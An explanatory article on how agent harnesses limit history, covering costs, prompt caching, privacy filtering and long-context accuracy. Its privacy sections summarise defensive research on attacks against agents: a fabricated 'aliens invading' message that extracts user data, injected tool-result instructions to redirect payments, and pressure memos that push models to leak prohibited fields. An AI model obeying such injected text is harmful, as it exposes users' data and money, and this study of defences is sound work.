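# Limiting how much history a language-model agent sees: recency windows and decision quality

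## What an agent sees at each step, and what a cap changes

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model. At each step the model reads a text describing the situation and writes an action, such as a search or a purchase. Software around the model performs the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The text grows as the agent works, and many systems limit how much of the past it includes, usually by keeping only the newest part. Such a limit, here called a *cap*, saves money but also determines what the agent can take into account. An agent with a badly chosen cap may lose track of an instruction or place the same order twice.

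The software around the model is called the *harness*. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the largest gains in agent reliability to changes in the harness rather than the model. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangChain, a company that makes agent software, raised the share of tasks completed on a benchmark called Terminal Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. That gain came from harness configuration in general, so it cannot all be attributed to history handling. But deciding what the model reads is one of the harness's main jobs, because the model retains nothing between calls.

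### No memory between calls

Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors bill by the token. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a Gemini token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API for the Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. In the guide's example, a request with a two-word greeting comes to 12 input tokens, and the follow-up request comes to 30 because it also includes the greeting and the reply. OpenAI likewise describes its text-generation requests as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's guide also mentions that the earlier replies in a request need not have come from Claude; the developer can write them. The model has no separate record to check them against, so the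 agent sees only the history that the harness supplies.

Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their servers, so the developer sends only what is new. This reduces transmission, but the model still has to read the earlier text, even though the storage can look like memory. OpenAI also bills all the earlier tokens in a stored chain as input each time.

### Three turns of a small agent

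Most agents follow a pattern named ReAct, a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a café. Its designer has written a *system prompt*, standing instructions that describe the job, list the available tools and set a spending limit of £200 a day. The owner then asks the agent to make sure there is enough milk for Saturday.

In turn 1 the model writes that it needs the stock level and calls the stock tool, which returns two figures: 14 litres in the fridge, 38 litres used last Saturday. In turn 2 it requests the supplier's prices. The supplier's system returns the entire catalogue, paper cups included. In turn 3 it orders 24 litres of whole milk and gets back an order number and a delivery slot on Friday morning. A fourth call lets the model read the confirmation and report that the job is done. With made-up but realistic token counts, the text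 grows like this:

| Call | What the model reads | Tokens added | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system prompt, task | 340 | 340 |
| 2 | system prompt, task, turn 1 | 120 | 460 |
| 3 | system prompt, task, turns 1–2 | 1,970 | 2,430 |
| 4 | system prompt, task, turns 1–3 | 200 | 2,630 |

The final text is 2,630 tokens long, but the model reads 5,860 tokens over the four calls because each call repeats what came before. The catalogue, which mattered for one decision, takes up nearly three quarters of the last call (1,900 tokens).

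That imbalance is typical of agents that use tools. An *observation* is what a tool or the environment returns after an action. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary runs, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Reading one source file or running one long test suite can add thousands of tokens.

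A *turn* here is one round of reasoning, action and observation. Chat documentation often uses the word differently. Anthropic's *Context windows*, for instance, mostly counts a user's message and the reply to it as a turn, which makes the café agent's whole job a single turn. Comparing two systems that both "keep the last ten turns" therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

An *event* is one entry in the agent's log, a smaller unit than a turn. Turn 3 produced two events, the order and the confirmation. Events can also arrive when the agent has done nothing, such as when the owner sends a message or the supplier changes a price. So with a cap of twenty events, the agent might see ten turns on a quiet day but none of its own actions on a busy morning.

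### Notation

Lindenbauer and colleagues write an agent's history in a form that makes different caps easy to compare. The history before turn t is

(system prompt, task, T1, ..., T(t−1))

and each turn T is a triple:

(reasoning, action, observation)

Before turn 1, the history holds only the system prompt and the task, which stay fixed throughout. At each turn t, the model uses the history to produce its reasoning and an action, and the environment returns an observation. The harness appends all three, so the history is one turn longer before turn t+1.

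A cap puts something shorter in place of the full history. The plainest version is a *recency window* of N turns. Once more than N turns have passed, the model reads

(system prompt, task, T(t−N), ..., T(t−1))

and the older turns are absent. They usually still exist in the harness's log, since a cap governs what enters the model's text and leaves storage alone.

Suppose the café agent ran with N = 1. At call 3, when it must decide how much milk to order, the model would see the system prompt, the task and turn 2, which includes the whole catalogue but not the stock figure from turn 1. Unless the reasoning in turn 2 happened to repeat "14 litres", the model would have to look the number up again or guess. The cap would save only 120 tokens on that call, because the long catalogue is in the turn it keeps. N = 1 is an extreme setting, but larger windows fail in the same way later in the run.

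Real systems may drop the reasoning part of each triple, even though the notation includes it. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's interface automatically removed the model's extended reasoning from earlier user turns, but required developers to send it back unchanged during a sequence of tool calls. OpenAI has a setting, for models that support it, that carries forward the available reasoning from all earlier turns. A designer who relies on the agent having access to its earlier reasoning should check which of these applies.

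### The window and the cap

The *context* is all the text given to the model for one call. The *context window* is the technical limit on how many tokens the model can handle in one call. OpenAI counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards this limit, so the history can never fill the whole window.

By late 2026 the leading models had context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small, cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in the software directory TrustList, gives the same figures for the successor released in November. AI Toolbox, a website that compares Gemini's limits, lists 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By Google's conversion rate, a million tokens is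 roughly 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

A cap is a limit set at any size below the window, and the person who sets it need not be the agent's designer. Claude Fable 5 has a 1-million-token window when a developer calls it directly, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for subscribers who chat with the same model. Android Authority has complained of a similar gap between the window Google advertises for a Gemini model and the one Gemini chat users get. A model's specification page is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent built on a product will read.

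Caps were first used out of necessity. The first widely used chat systems had windows of only a few thousand tokens, so when a conversation grew too long, the software dropped the oldest messages to make room for new ones, an arrangement engineers call "first in, first out". Google's *Long context* says that small windows caused much of what limited language models in practice, and that they drove the rapid adoption of retrieval, in which software searches a larger store and gives the model only the passages that match. Systems also often cut text without notice. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* says that Claude models before Sonnet 3.7 did this when text exceeded the window, and that later ones returned an error. Since the 4.5 generation, the interface accepts the request and, if the model runs out of room while writing, stops with a label giving the reason. Windows grew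 in the meantime, to 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and then to 200,000 as the standard for Claude, with a million available only to some customers as a trial.

The café agent averages about 760 tokens a turn, so a million-token window would hold roughly 1,300 turns. A coding agent that reads large files could still fill the window in a few hundred. Most agents no longer need a cap to fit within the window, so designers who set one do so by choice, for reasons such as price or the loss of accuracy in very long contexts. Failures caused by a cap are harder to notice, because the agent still gives an ordinary-looking answer when the cap drops something important, whereas an overfull window now produces an error or a labelled stop.

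### Two senses of "need-to-know"

Designers sometimes say a cap shows the agent information on a "need-to-know" basis. The phrase comes from the handling of secrets, and applied to agents it covers two separate questions, relevance (whether the next decision depends on an item) and permission (whether this agent, acting for this person, may see it).

Whether an agent may see a piece of information and whether that information is relevant are separate questions. The café agent may read the supplier's catalogue, but no longer needs it after placing the order. The discount that the same supplier gives a rival café would be relevant to the next order, but the agent should not see it. Zhu and colleagues raise the permission problem for harnesses that serve several customers at once, where context or memory can leak from one customer's session into another's. They call such a leak "both a correctness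 failure and a security failure" and argue that the runtime itself must keep the sessions separate.

A recency window doesn't filter out events the agent isn't permitted to see. If the rival's discount had just been logged, a window of the last ten events would include it in the model's input. The discount would drop out ten events later, after the agent had read it and perhaps acted on it.

Designers use recency as a stand-in for relevance mainly because it takes little computation. The harness needs only a counter to select history by age. To select by relevance, it would have to predict which parts of the history the next decision will depend on before the model has made that decision. Another model can attempt the prediction, but this requires an extra call and the prediction may be wrong.

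Recency is also often a good stand-in for relevance. An agent's next action usually follows up its last observation, and a new reading of the same thing (a price, a file after an edit) replaces the old one. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested coding agents built on five model configurations, replacing every observation older than ten turns with a short placeholder. The share of problems solved fell significantly in only one of the five. The researchers kept all of the agents' reasoning and actions, however old, so the result supports using recency to decide which tool output to keep, but not discarding whole turns.

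Zhu and colleagues state the general objection: "Truncation preserves recency, not relevance". They argue that an observation that was critical three steps ago may be noise now, while a constraint the user stated at the start of the session still applies. Recency is therefore a plausible guide to relevance where new information supersedes old and the harness keeps standing instructions outside the window, but a bad one for anything that stays true without being mentioned again.

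In a bank account, for example, the transactions are events, and the balance is the *current state*, meaning what is true now as a result of those events. Someone who sees only the last ten transactions and no balance cannot tell how much money is in the account, however carefully they read them.

The café agent can have the same problem. Suppose it ordered the 24 litres on Monday, and by Wednesday fifty newer events have entered the log. The milk is not due until Friday, so the stock tool still reports too little for Saturday. Under a cap of twenty events, the model sees the low stock figure but not the order. Buying more milk is reasonable given that text, and the café ends up with twice what it needs. Including the line "open orders: 24 litres whole milk, due Friday" in every call would prevent the mistake under any cap on events, and would add only about a dozen tokens.

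## Cost, capacity and confidentiality as reasons for a cap

Designers would have reasons to cap an agent's history even if the model could read a million tokens without missing a detail. Reading costs money and takes time, a long run eventually exceeds the context window, and the log may contain information the agent isn't authorized to see. These reasons call for different caps. The most familiar rule, keeping the last N turns, saves less money than it appears to and doesn't protect confidential information.

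### The bill for a hundred calls

Take an agent that makes 100 calls. Every call begins with the same 3,000 tokens of system prompt and task, and every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. With the full history in view, call k reads

3,000 + 2,000 × (k − 1)

tokens, which is 3,000 at the first call and 201,000 at the hundredth. Over the run the openings add up to 300,000 tokens and the history to 2,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 99), or 9.9 million, so the model reads 10.2 million in all. Because it rereads every turn at each later call, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. A run of 200 calls would read about 40 million.

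A window of the last 10 turns stops that growth. The first 11 calls still include the full history, each of the other 89 has 23,000 input tokens, and the run totals 2.19 million. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the run costs $81.60 with the full history and $17.52 with the window. Output costs extra, but the amount is about the same in both cases unless the capped agent needs more turns to look up information the window dropped.

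This is the usual cost argument for a cap. It holds when an agent's operator pays full price for every token, which few operators now need to do.

### How caching changes the answer

With *prompt caching*, the provider saves the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Reused tokens cost a fraction of the normal price. The match must start at the first token, and OpenAI warns that nothing after the first change can match. Caching works well for an agent that only appends to its history, because each prompt is the previous prompt plus one turn.

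If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the full-history rule in the example incurs the full price for 201,000 tokens, each on its first reading, and a tenth of that price for the other 9,999,000. Before any charge for storing the reused tokens, the total equals the cost of about 1.2 million full-price tokens.

Over the run, an agent with a 10-turn window costs one and a half times as much as the uncapped agent, though it reads only about a fifth as much text. Once the window is full, each new turn pushes out the oldest one, which stood directly after the opening. This shifts all the later text, so the cache covers only the opening. Each call then costs the equivalent of 300 tokens for the opening plus 20,000 for the ten turns, and the run totals about 1.84 million. The full history keeps growing, so the window eventually becomes cheaper, but only after call 172.

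Cutting the history in blocks avoids most of the problem. The history can grow to 30 turns before it is cut to the newest 10 and starts growing again. The agent then reads 3.9 million tokens over the run, far more than with the sliding window, but the cuts break the cache only four times in 100 calls, and the cost falls to the equivalent of about 636,000 tokens.

Actual discounts are now often deeper than nine-tenths. As of December 2026, Anthropic charges 0.1 times the input price for reused tokens on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges 0.1 times on most models from GPT-5.6 onwards and 0.05 times on four newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike the simple version, both companies' terms also set a higher price for tokens stored in the cache, at 1.25 times the input price instead of the normal price. The table applies Fable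 5.2's terms to the same 100 calls and assumes that the harness stores only the opening once the sliding window is full.

| Rule | Tokens read | Full-price equivalent, reuse at a tenth | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 10,200,000 | 1,200,900 | $81.60 | $4.01 |
| Last 10 turns, sliding | 2,190,000 | 1,841,700 | $17.52 | $14.55 |
| Grow to 30 turns, cut to 10 | 3,900,000 | 635,700 | $31.20 | $3.46 |

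A harness that stores the sliding window's text at every call pays the 1.25 rate for text it will never reuse, which raises its bill to about $18, slightly more than without caching. The sliding window would then not become cheaper than the full history until call 692, well after the history had filled the model's million-token window. The block rule costs only 55 cents less than the full history. For an agent making calls in quick succession on such a model, cost is little reason to cap the history in a run of this length.

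Calls must come in quick succession to reuse the cache, because cache entries expire. Writing to the cache at 1.25 times the input price keeps an entry for five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Anthropic charges 2 times the input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 2.5 times for 12 hours. A coding agent that calls the model every few seconds is rarely affected. The café agent might act at opening time and again after lunch, so its cache would often have expired. Its costs would then be close to those in the no-caching column, where a cap still saves nearly four-fifths of the input bill. The opening of its prompt is also only 340 tokens long, while OpenAI's minimum for caching is 1,024 on current models, so with a short sliding window the agent might have nothing to reuse even on a busy day.

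Some providers also charge more per token for prompts above a certain length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and reused tokens count towards that length. The example agent would exceed it at its fiftieth call, when the history reaches 49 turns. A cap of 48 turns keeps every call at the lower price, so in this case the price list alone determines the right cap.

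The savings from caching a system prompt depend on how much of the agent's input it makes up. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) ran long agent tasks with and without caching and found that the best setting, which cached the system prompt for both models, cut costs by 78.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45.9% on GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4o is lower largely because OpenAI discounts reused tokens by only half on that model. Savings this close to the maximum discount are possible only if the system prompt made up most of the input. Caching the system prompt alone would save less for an agent with a short prompt and a long history.

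Providers have built the block rule into their own tools. By default, OpenAI's interface for live voice conversations removes just enough old messages to fit its 32,000-token window. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* calls this naive because it moves the start of the conversation at every turn. The `retention_ratio` setting makes cuts larger and less frequent. At 0.7, the server drops about the oldest 30% at once. Anthropic's tool for clearing old observations has a similar setting, `clear_at_least`, which sets the minimum number of tokens to remove each time. Anthropic's documentation explains that each clearing invalidates the cached text, so it should remove enough to be worth the cost.

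The drawback of a block rule is uneven memory. In the example, the agent sees 30 turns just before a cut and 10 just after it, so the same question can get a well-informed answer on one call and a poorly informed one on the next.

Cutting history can also make a request fail. Anthropic warns that when a developer's program edits earlier turns, the model's saved reasoning in all later turns can become invalid. For accounts created since the end of August 2026, the API rejects requests that contain invalid reasoning unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the invalid parts. A recency window built by the developer may therefore work on an older account but fail on a new one.

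### Delay and the end of the window

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write its first word, and engineers measure this wait as *time to first token*. Without a cache, the model has to process 201,000 tokens at the hundredth call in the example. With a cache and an append-only history, it processes only the 2,000 new ones. With the sliding window, it processes 20,000 at every call, ten times as many as with the cached history, although the prompt is much shorter.

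Caching saves more time on longer prompts. In a test reported in *Prompt Caching 201*, cached prompts of 1,024 tokens produced their first token 7% sooner than uncached ones, while prompts of more than 150,000 tokens did so 67% sooner. *Don't Break the Cache* found reductions in time to first token of 22.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.9% on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, a request may get the cached price without running any faster. A long cached history also still adds some delay, because the model uses the stored text to generate each new token.

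So delay is a reason for a cap mainly when the cache often misses and somebody is waiting. A customer on the telephone notices two extra seconds, but the designer of an agent that runs overnight can ignore delay.

Capacity is a simpler reason for a cap, because the context window has a fixed size. The example agent would fill a million-token window at about call 500. If each turn added 20,000 tokens, as a few large source files might, the window would fill at about call 50. A run that stops because the window is full has already spent nearly all the money the task could cost, and may have produced nothing useful. In the example, input alone would have cost about $60 by call 500 on Fable 5.2 with caching, and about $2,000 without it.

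Removing old material keeps a run from overflowing the context window. In a 100-turn web search test that Anthropic reported in 2025, clearing old tool results let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have failed when the context ran out, and cut token use by 84%. How often runs overflow depends on the window budget, but an agent whose jobs vary in length needs some rule for the longest ones. If capacity is the only concern, the harness can leave the history alone until it approaches the limit and then make one large cut, which leaves short runs untouched and disturbs the cache as little as possible. The cut has to come early enough to leave room for the model's output.

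### Least privilege applied to context

Cost, delay and capacity depend on how much text the model reads, while confidentiality depends entirely on what the text contains. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the computer security principle of *least privilege*, under which a program should have only the rights its task requires. For an agent's context, the relevant right is the right to read, so each call should contain the data its task needs and no other sensitive data.

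*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that an agent acts with its user's authority and often holds broader permissions than any one task requires. A chatbot's designer could protect privacy by checking the final answer, but an agent can also disclose information in a database query, in the details it passes to a tool, in a note it saves to memory or in a message to another agent. Withholding an item from the context prevents all of these disclosures for that model call, because the model can't pass on information it hasn't received.

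Suppose the café agent starts a second agent, called a *sub-agent*, to negotiate next month's milk price. The sub-agent needs the expected quantity, the delivery days and the highest price the owner will accept. The log also contains the staff rota, the café's bank balance and an email about a late rent payment. A least-privilege filter passes on only the three items the sub-agent needs. If the supplier's own agent then asks how the business is doing, the sub-agent can't reveal the bank balance or the late rent because it never received them.

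Deciding what the task needs is the hard part. A fixed list works for a handful of known tasks but not for a general assistant, because the same fact can be proper to share in one setting and improper in another. For example, an assistant needs to share a patient's medical history to book a clinic appointment but not to book a restaurant table. Designers have therefore used a language model, which they call a *data minimizer*, to make the decision.

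*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent restricted to the data its task requires. The researchers first tested an assistant that had the user's whole profile in its system prompt and instructions to share only what the task required. Against ordinary questions, the version built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld. That fell to 45% after a single message in which the outside party invented a new context, such as a restaurant's booking system claiming that aliens were invading and that it needed the user's details to save the Earth.

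Their remedy splits the work between two models. The first, the minimizer, reads the profile and the user's own description of the task, then selects the suitable items. It runs before any contact with the outside party, so nothing that party writes can influence the selection. The second model holds the conversation and sees only the selected items. Under the same attack, this design protected 97% of the data. The remaining leaks occurred because the minimizer selected items the task didn't call for.

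Bagdasarian and colleagues report only a small loss of usefulness, but they tested the design under favourable conditions, with a tidy profile of labelled fields and one question per conversation. In longer jobs, the agent can legitimately need information that the user's description didn't cover. The system then has to ask the user for permission, because letting the conversation widen the agent's access would recreate the vulnerability the design is meant to remove.

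### What filtering costs in completed tasks

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) later applies the same idea to agents that use tools, in a framework named AgentSandbox. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outsiders. For each task it creates a temporary agent, which deals with external services and lasts only until the task ends. A data minimizer between the two checks every piece of information the temporary agent requests. When a release looks risky and the benefit doesn't justify it, the minimizer can have the agent ask the user for a reason instead of refusing. Separate filters check the traffic with outside services and the results that go back to the persistent agent. The framework also revises its sharing rules by trying variants and keeping those that do best on a score combining task success with privacy.

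The researchers tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging. The attacks hid false instructions in tool results, such as a note in a bank record to send money elsewhere. When there was no attack, the agent completed an average of 83.8% of tasks across the four areas without a defence and 82.0% with AgentSandbox. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with AgentSandbox. Without it, the success rates for the four areas average 44.4%, although the paper's text gives 58.84%.

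A loss of 1.8 points amounts to a few tasks out of 97, so the protection seems to reduce task completion only slightly. The test gives limited evidence about minimizing data, though, because Zhang and colleagues tested the whole framework and never the minimizer alone. The prompt they print for the minimizer also deals largely with which tools to allow, and the user's profile is one item on a longer list. In the defended case they describe in detail, the agent read the false instruction, and the framework kept it from acting on it by forbidding the payment tool. A blunter defence in the same test removed every tool that the task didn't seem to need. It also held successful attacks down, to 8.9%, but task completion fell to 71.2%.

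A blunt filter does even more harm when it works on data. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) studies systems in which several agents pass information to one another. It cites an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, in which blanket redaction of sensitive values lowered task success by 30 to 65 percentage points. For example, a delivery agent can't deliver to a redacted address. The paper's own filter checks whether the recipient may have each sensitive value and alters only the values the recipient may not have.

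Without any filter, 96.7% of the disclosures that Ogundoyin and Ikram tracked went through. Blanket redaction reduced that to 28.3% but preserved only 20.5% of the legitimate disclosures. A filter based on who was receiving the data gave nearly the same protection, reducing the figure to 29.25%, while preserving 94.1% of the legitimate disclosures. Of the cases that this filter still let through, 95.5% were values that the software had failed to recognize as sensitive, so better rules about recipients would not have caught them.

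*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a stricter limit, under which each request includes only what a single judgment needs. The paper studies applications built on a new class of models that return a typed answer with a probability, such as "allow: 0.93", instead of free text. An application may be entitled to hold a customer's record but not to send it to the company that runs the model. Using the same rule to reduce the data in every request may remove evidence needed for one judgment and leave in sensitive data that is unnecessary for another.

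Their survey of 1,359 security flaws in 523 applications shows both kinds of error. Unintended transmission of sensitive data was the most common type, with 202 cases, although these leaks rarely ranked as severe. Poor screening of what went to the model caused 154 flaws, and incomplete or inaccurate context caused 68. One application screened its text for passwords and keys before sending it, but the search pattern didn't allow for a quotation mark after "api_key", so the key went through.

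Li and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, so it is unknown how many wrong judgments it would cause. They suggest finding out what each judgment needs by removing items from the context and checking whether the answer changes. The proposal would also reduce the savings from caching, since requests with different contexts share little text beyond their instructions.

### Data the agent is allowed to read

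A filter on the context can't protect data that the agent needs. The café agent has to know the owner's home address to send a parcel there, but being allowed to see the address for that purpose doesn't stop the agent from putting it in a message to the milk supplier.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of leak in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. They gave five model configurations from DeepSeek and Anthropic an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call to prepare a product offer. The stated policy prohibited using certain fields for that purpose, but a memo beside the task claimed that the same fields were required, for example by an audit. The researchers varied the pressure in the memo and the strictness of the policy over 120 sessions.

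Every configuration leaked in some sessions, from 20.8% for the best to 75.0% for the worst. Sessions that leaked usually leaked nearly everything, with an average of 3.25 of the four fields. Stricter instructions reduced the overall rate from 66.7% under the weakest policy to 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing, while the three Claude ones leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. This shows that a privacy instruction in the prompt may work on one model but not another. The samples are small and the tool calls had no real destination, so the figures don't predict how often deployed agents leak.

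Dong and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should inspect each tool call before it runs and compare every field with its purpose and destination. This check complements the minimizer, which limits what can leak, by controlling where the remaining data may go.

### Why a recency window doesn't protect secrets

Even a window of one turn would have prevented none of the leaks in the experiments above, although a short history does reduce what the model sees. Bagdasarian and colleagues kept the user's profile in the system prompt, which a cap on history does not affect, and the attack needed only one message. The leaks that Dong and colleagues recorded took place within one call.

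A recency window also lets in any sensitive event that has just been logged, like the rival café's discount, and the agent's next action may be a message to an outsider. For example, the barista who was going to take in Friday's milk might email the café to say she has a hospital appointment and what it is for. The harness wakes the agent, which has to ask the supplier for a later delivery. Even a window of one event would contain the reason for her appointment. A least-privilege filter would pass on only something like "Friday delivery must come after 11", which is all the agent needs to write to the supplier.

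The agent may also copy the reason into its own notes, which stay in the window after the email has left it. A short window can even make disclosure more likely by dropping the instruction that forbids it. Suppose the owner wrote on Monday that suppliers must not hear about staff matters, and the harness treats that instruction as an ordinary event. Twenty later events are enough to push it out of a twenty-event window, and the agent would then write to the supplier while it could still see the diagnosis but not the instruction. Permission therefore has to be settled for each item before the recency rule chooses among the permitted items.

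## How a longer history affects an agent's reasoning

Limiting an agent's history could be worthwhile even if reading more took no extra time or money, because agents sometimes make worse decisions when they see more of the past. Three separate effects contribute. Length alone can lower a model's accuracy, even when the extra text is blank. The extra text can also mislead the model, for instance by giving a price that has since changed. Finally, models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier actions, including mistakes. A recency window always shortens the text, but it removes an outdated price or a past mistake only if that item is old enough to fall outside the window.

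### Length without new information

In the usual test of a long context, called *needle in a haystack*, a tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated document and asks a question that the sentence answers. By 2025 leading models scored almost perfectly on it. Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, argued that the test is too easy because the question usually shares words with the needle. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports results for 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on harder versions of the test. Chroma gains commercially if developers distrust long contexts, but it published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

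For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles, some close to the question's wording and some much vaguer. For each question and needle, it then varied only the amount of surrounding text. The better models answered well from vague needles when the text was short. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster for the vague needles.

Chroma also added *distractors*, sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. For example, when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor was about the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. An agent's log contains many similar distractors, such as last week's price or the stock level before a delivery.

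The needle's position in the text made no notable difference in these tests, although *Lost in the Middle* (2024) had found that models were worst at using information from the middle of a long input. But shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text improved results on average across the 18 models, which Chroma couldn't explain.

The test closest to an agent's situation used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats. Chroma gave each model 306 questions in two forms, one with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and one with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens). All the models did better with the short form. Letting them reason before answering raised both scores but didn't close the gap. The Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the chat history didn't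 give the dates of two events, although it did. An agent that makes this error can look the fact up again, whereas an agent that is confidently wrong will base its next action on the wrong answer.

People had already marked the relevant passages for Chroma's short version, so it shows what a perfect cap could achieve. A recency window of 300 tokens would have missed most of those passages. The result therefore supports leaving out irrelevant text, but not old text in particular.

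It also doesn't show whether the models failed to find the passage in 113,000 tokens or found it and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put filler between the evidence and the question in ordinary test problems, and in a separate run they asked the model to recite both word for word. With problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stretched to 30,000 tokens, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%.

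The filler in that test was a collection of essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank spaces. At 30,000 spaces, Llama and another small open model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7% on every task. Performance still dropped by up to 20% when the evidence was moved to the end, right beside the question. Finally, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not use it. The model then had the same words to work from as in the short version, and only the distance between evidence and question was larger. Llama had summed three numbers from a list correctly 97% of the time in the short version, but its accuracy fell by 50 percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens in between.

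The scores of larger commercial models fell much less. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost 7 points on school mathematics, 3 on coding and 1 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues connect the drops to earlier findings that training leaves models with a position bias.

Their remedy uses two calls: the model copies out the relevant evidence in the first, then solves the problem from that copy alone in the second. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a question-answering test at 32,000 tokens, it raised GPT-4o's score from 68.4% to 72.4%. Before each order, the café agent could similarly list the stock level, open orders and current price, then decide from that list. The method adds a call to each decision and depends on the first call finding all the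 relevant evidence.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor estimate of what a current model loses. *When Does Memory Help?* (September 2026) is more recent and compares ways of giving tool-using agents their past. Replaying the full history gave strong accuracy, but it used 2.7 times the tokens and was weaker on tasks that required combining several facts. The agents tended to act on the facts worded most like the task and pass over the others. Current agents may therefore have less trouble finding a single fact in a long record than using several together.

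### Agents that remember grievances

Unlike blank spaces, an agent's real history concerns its current task and can influence its next choice. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in repeated games.

The study used four games in which each player can gain by acting selfishly, though everyone does better if all cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting pays more whatever the other player does. In the Public Goods Game, players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and is then shared. In the Trust Game, a player gains by handing over money only if the other player returns enough of it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a sum, and the lower claim earns a bonus, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

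Two or three copies of the same model played each game for up to 500 rounds. The researchers instructed them to aim for the highest long-term reward and told them that another round was very likely (for example, a 99% chance). Before each choice, an agent saw every player's decisions from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers tested seven open models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and ran each setting three times.

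Liu and colleagues classify a longer history as reducing cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for five combinations, by the number of past rounds the agent could see.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
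| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first three rows show the typical pattern, with little cooperation when agents see no history, a peak when they see one or two rounds, and then a long decline as they see more. Having no history was usually worse than having a long one. In the Public Goods and Trust Games, every model except Mistral cooperated less than 12% of the time when it saw no past rounds, since an agent can't reward or punish behaviour it doesn't see. The 18 declines differ greatly in size. One of them, Mistral's in the Trust Game, was only from 37.8% to 34.8% between 2 and 80 rounds. For some averages, the three runs also differed widely. In the Public Goods Game with 80 rounds in view, Llama-4-Scout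 averaged 45.8% with a standard deviation of 24 points.

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a cycle of retaliation. Sooner or later one agent defects and the other answers in kind. Both defections soon drop out of a two-round history, and cooperation can restart, but they stay in an 80-round history for 80 rounds, along with every retaliation that follows. The agents' written reasoning changed accordingly. With the longer history, GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "trust" and "sustain" 57% less often in its reasoning, while it used words such as "betray" and "risk" about as often as before.

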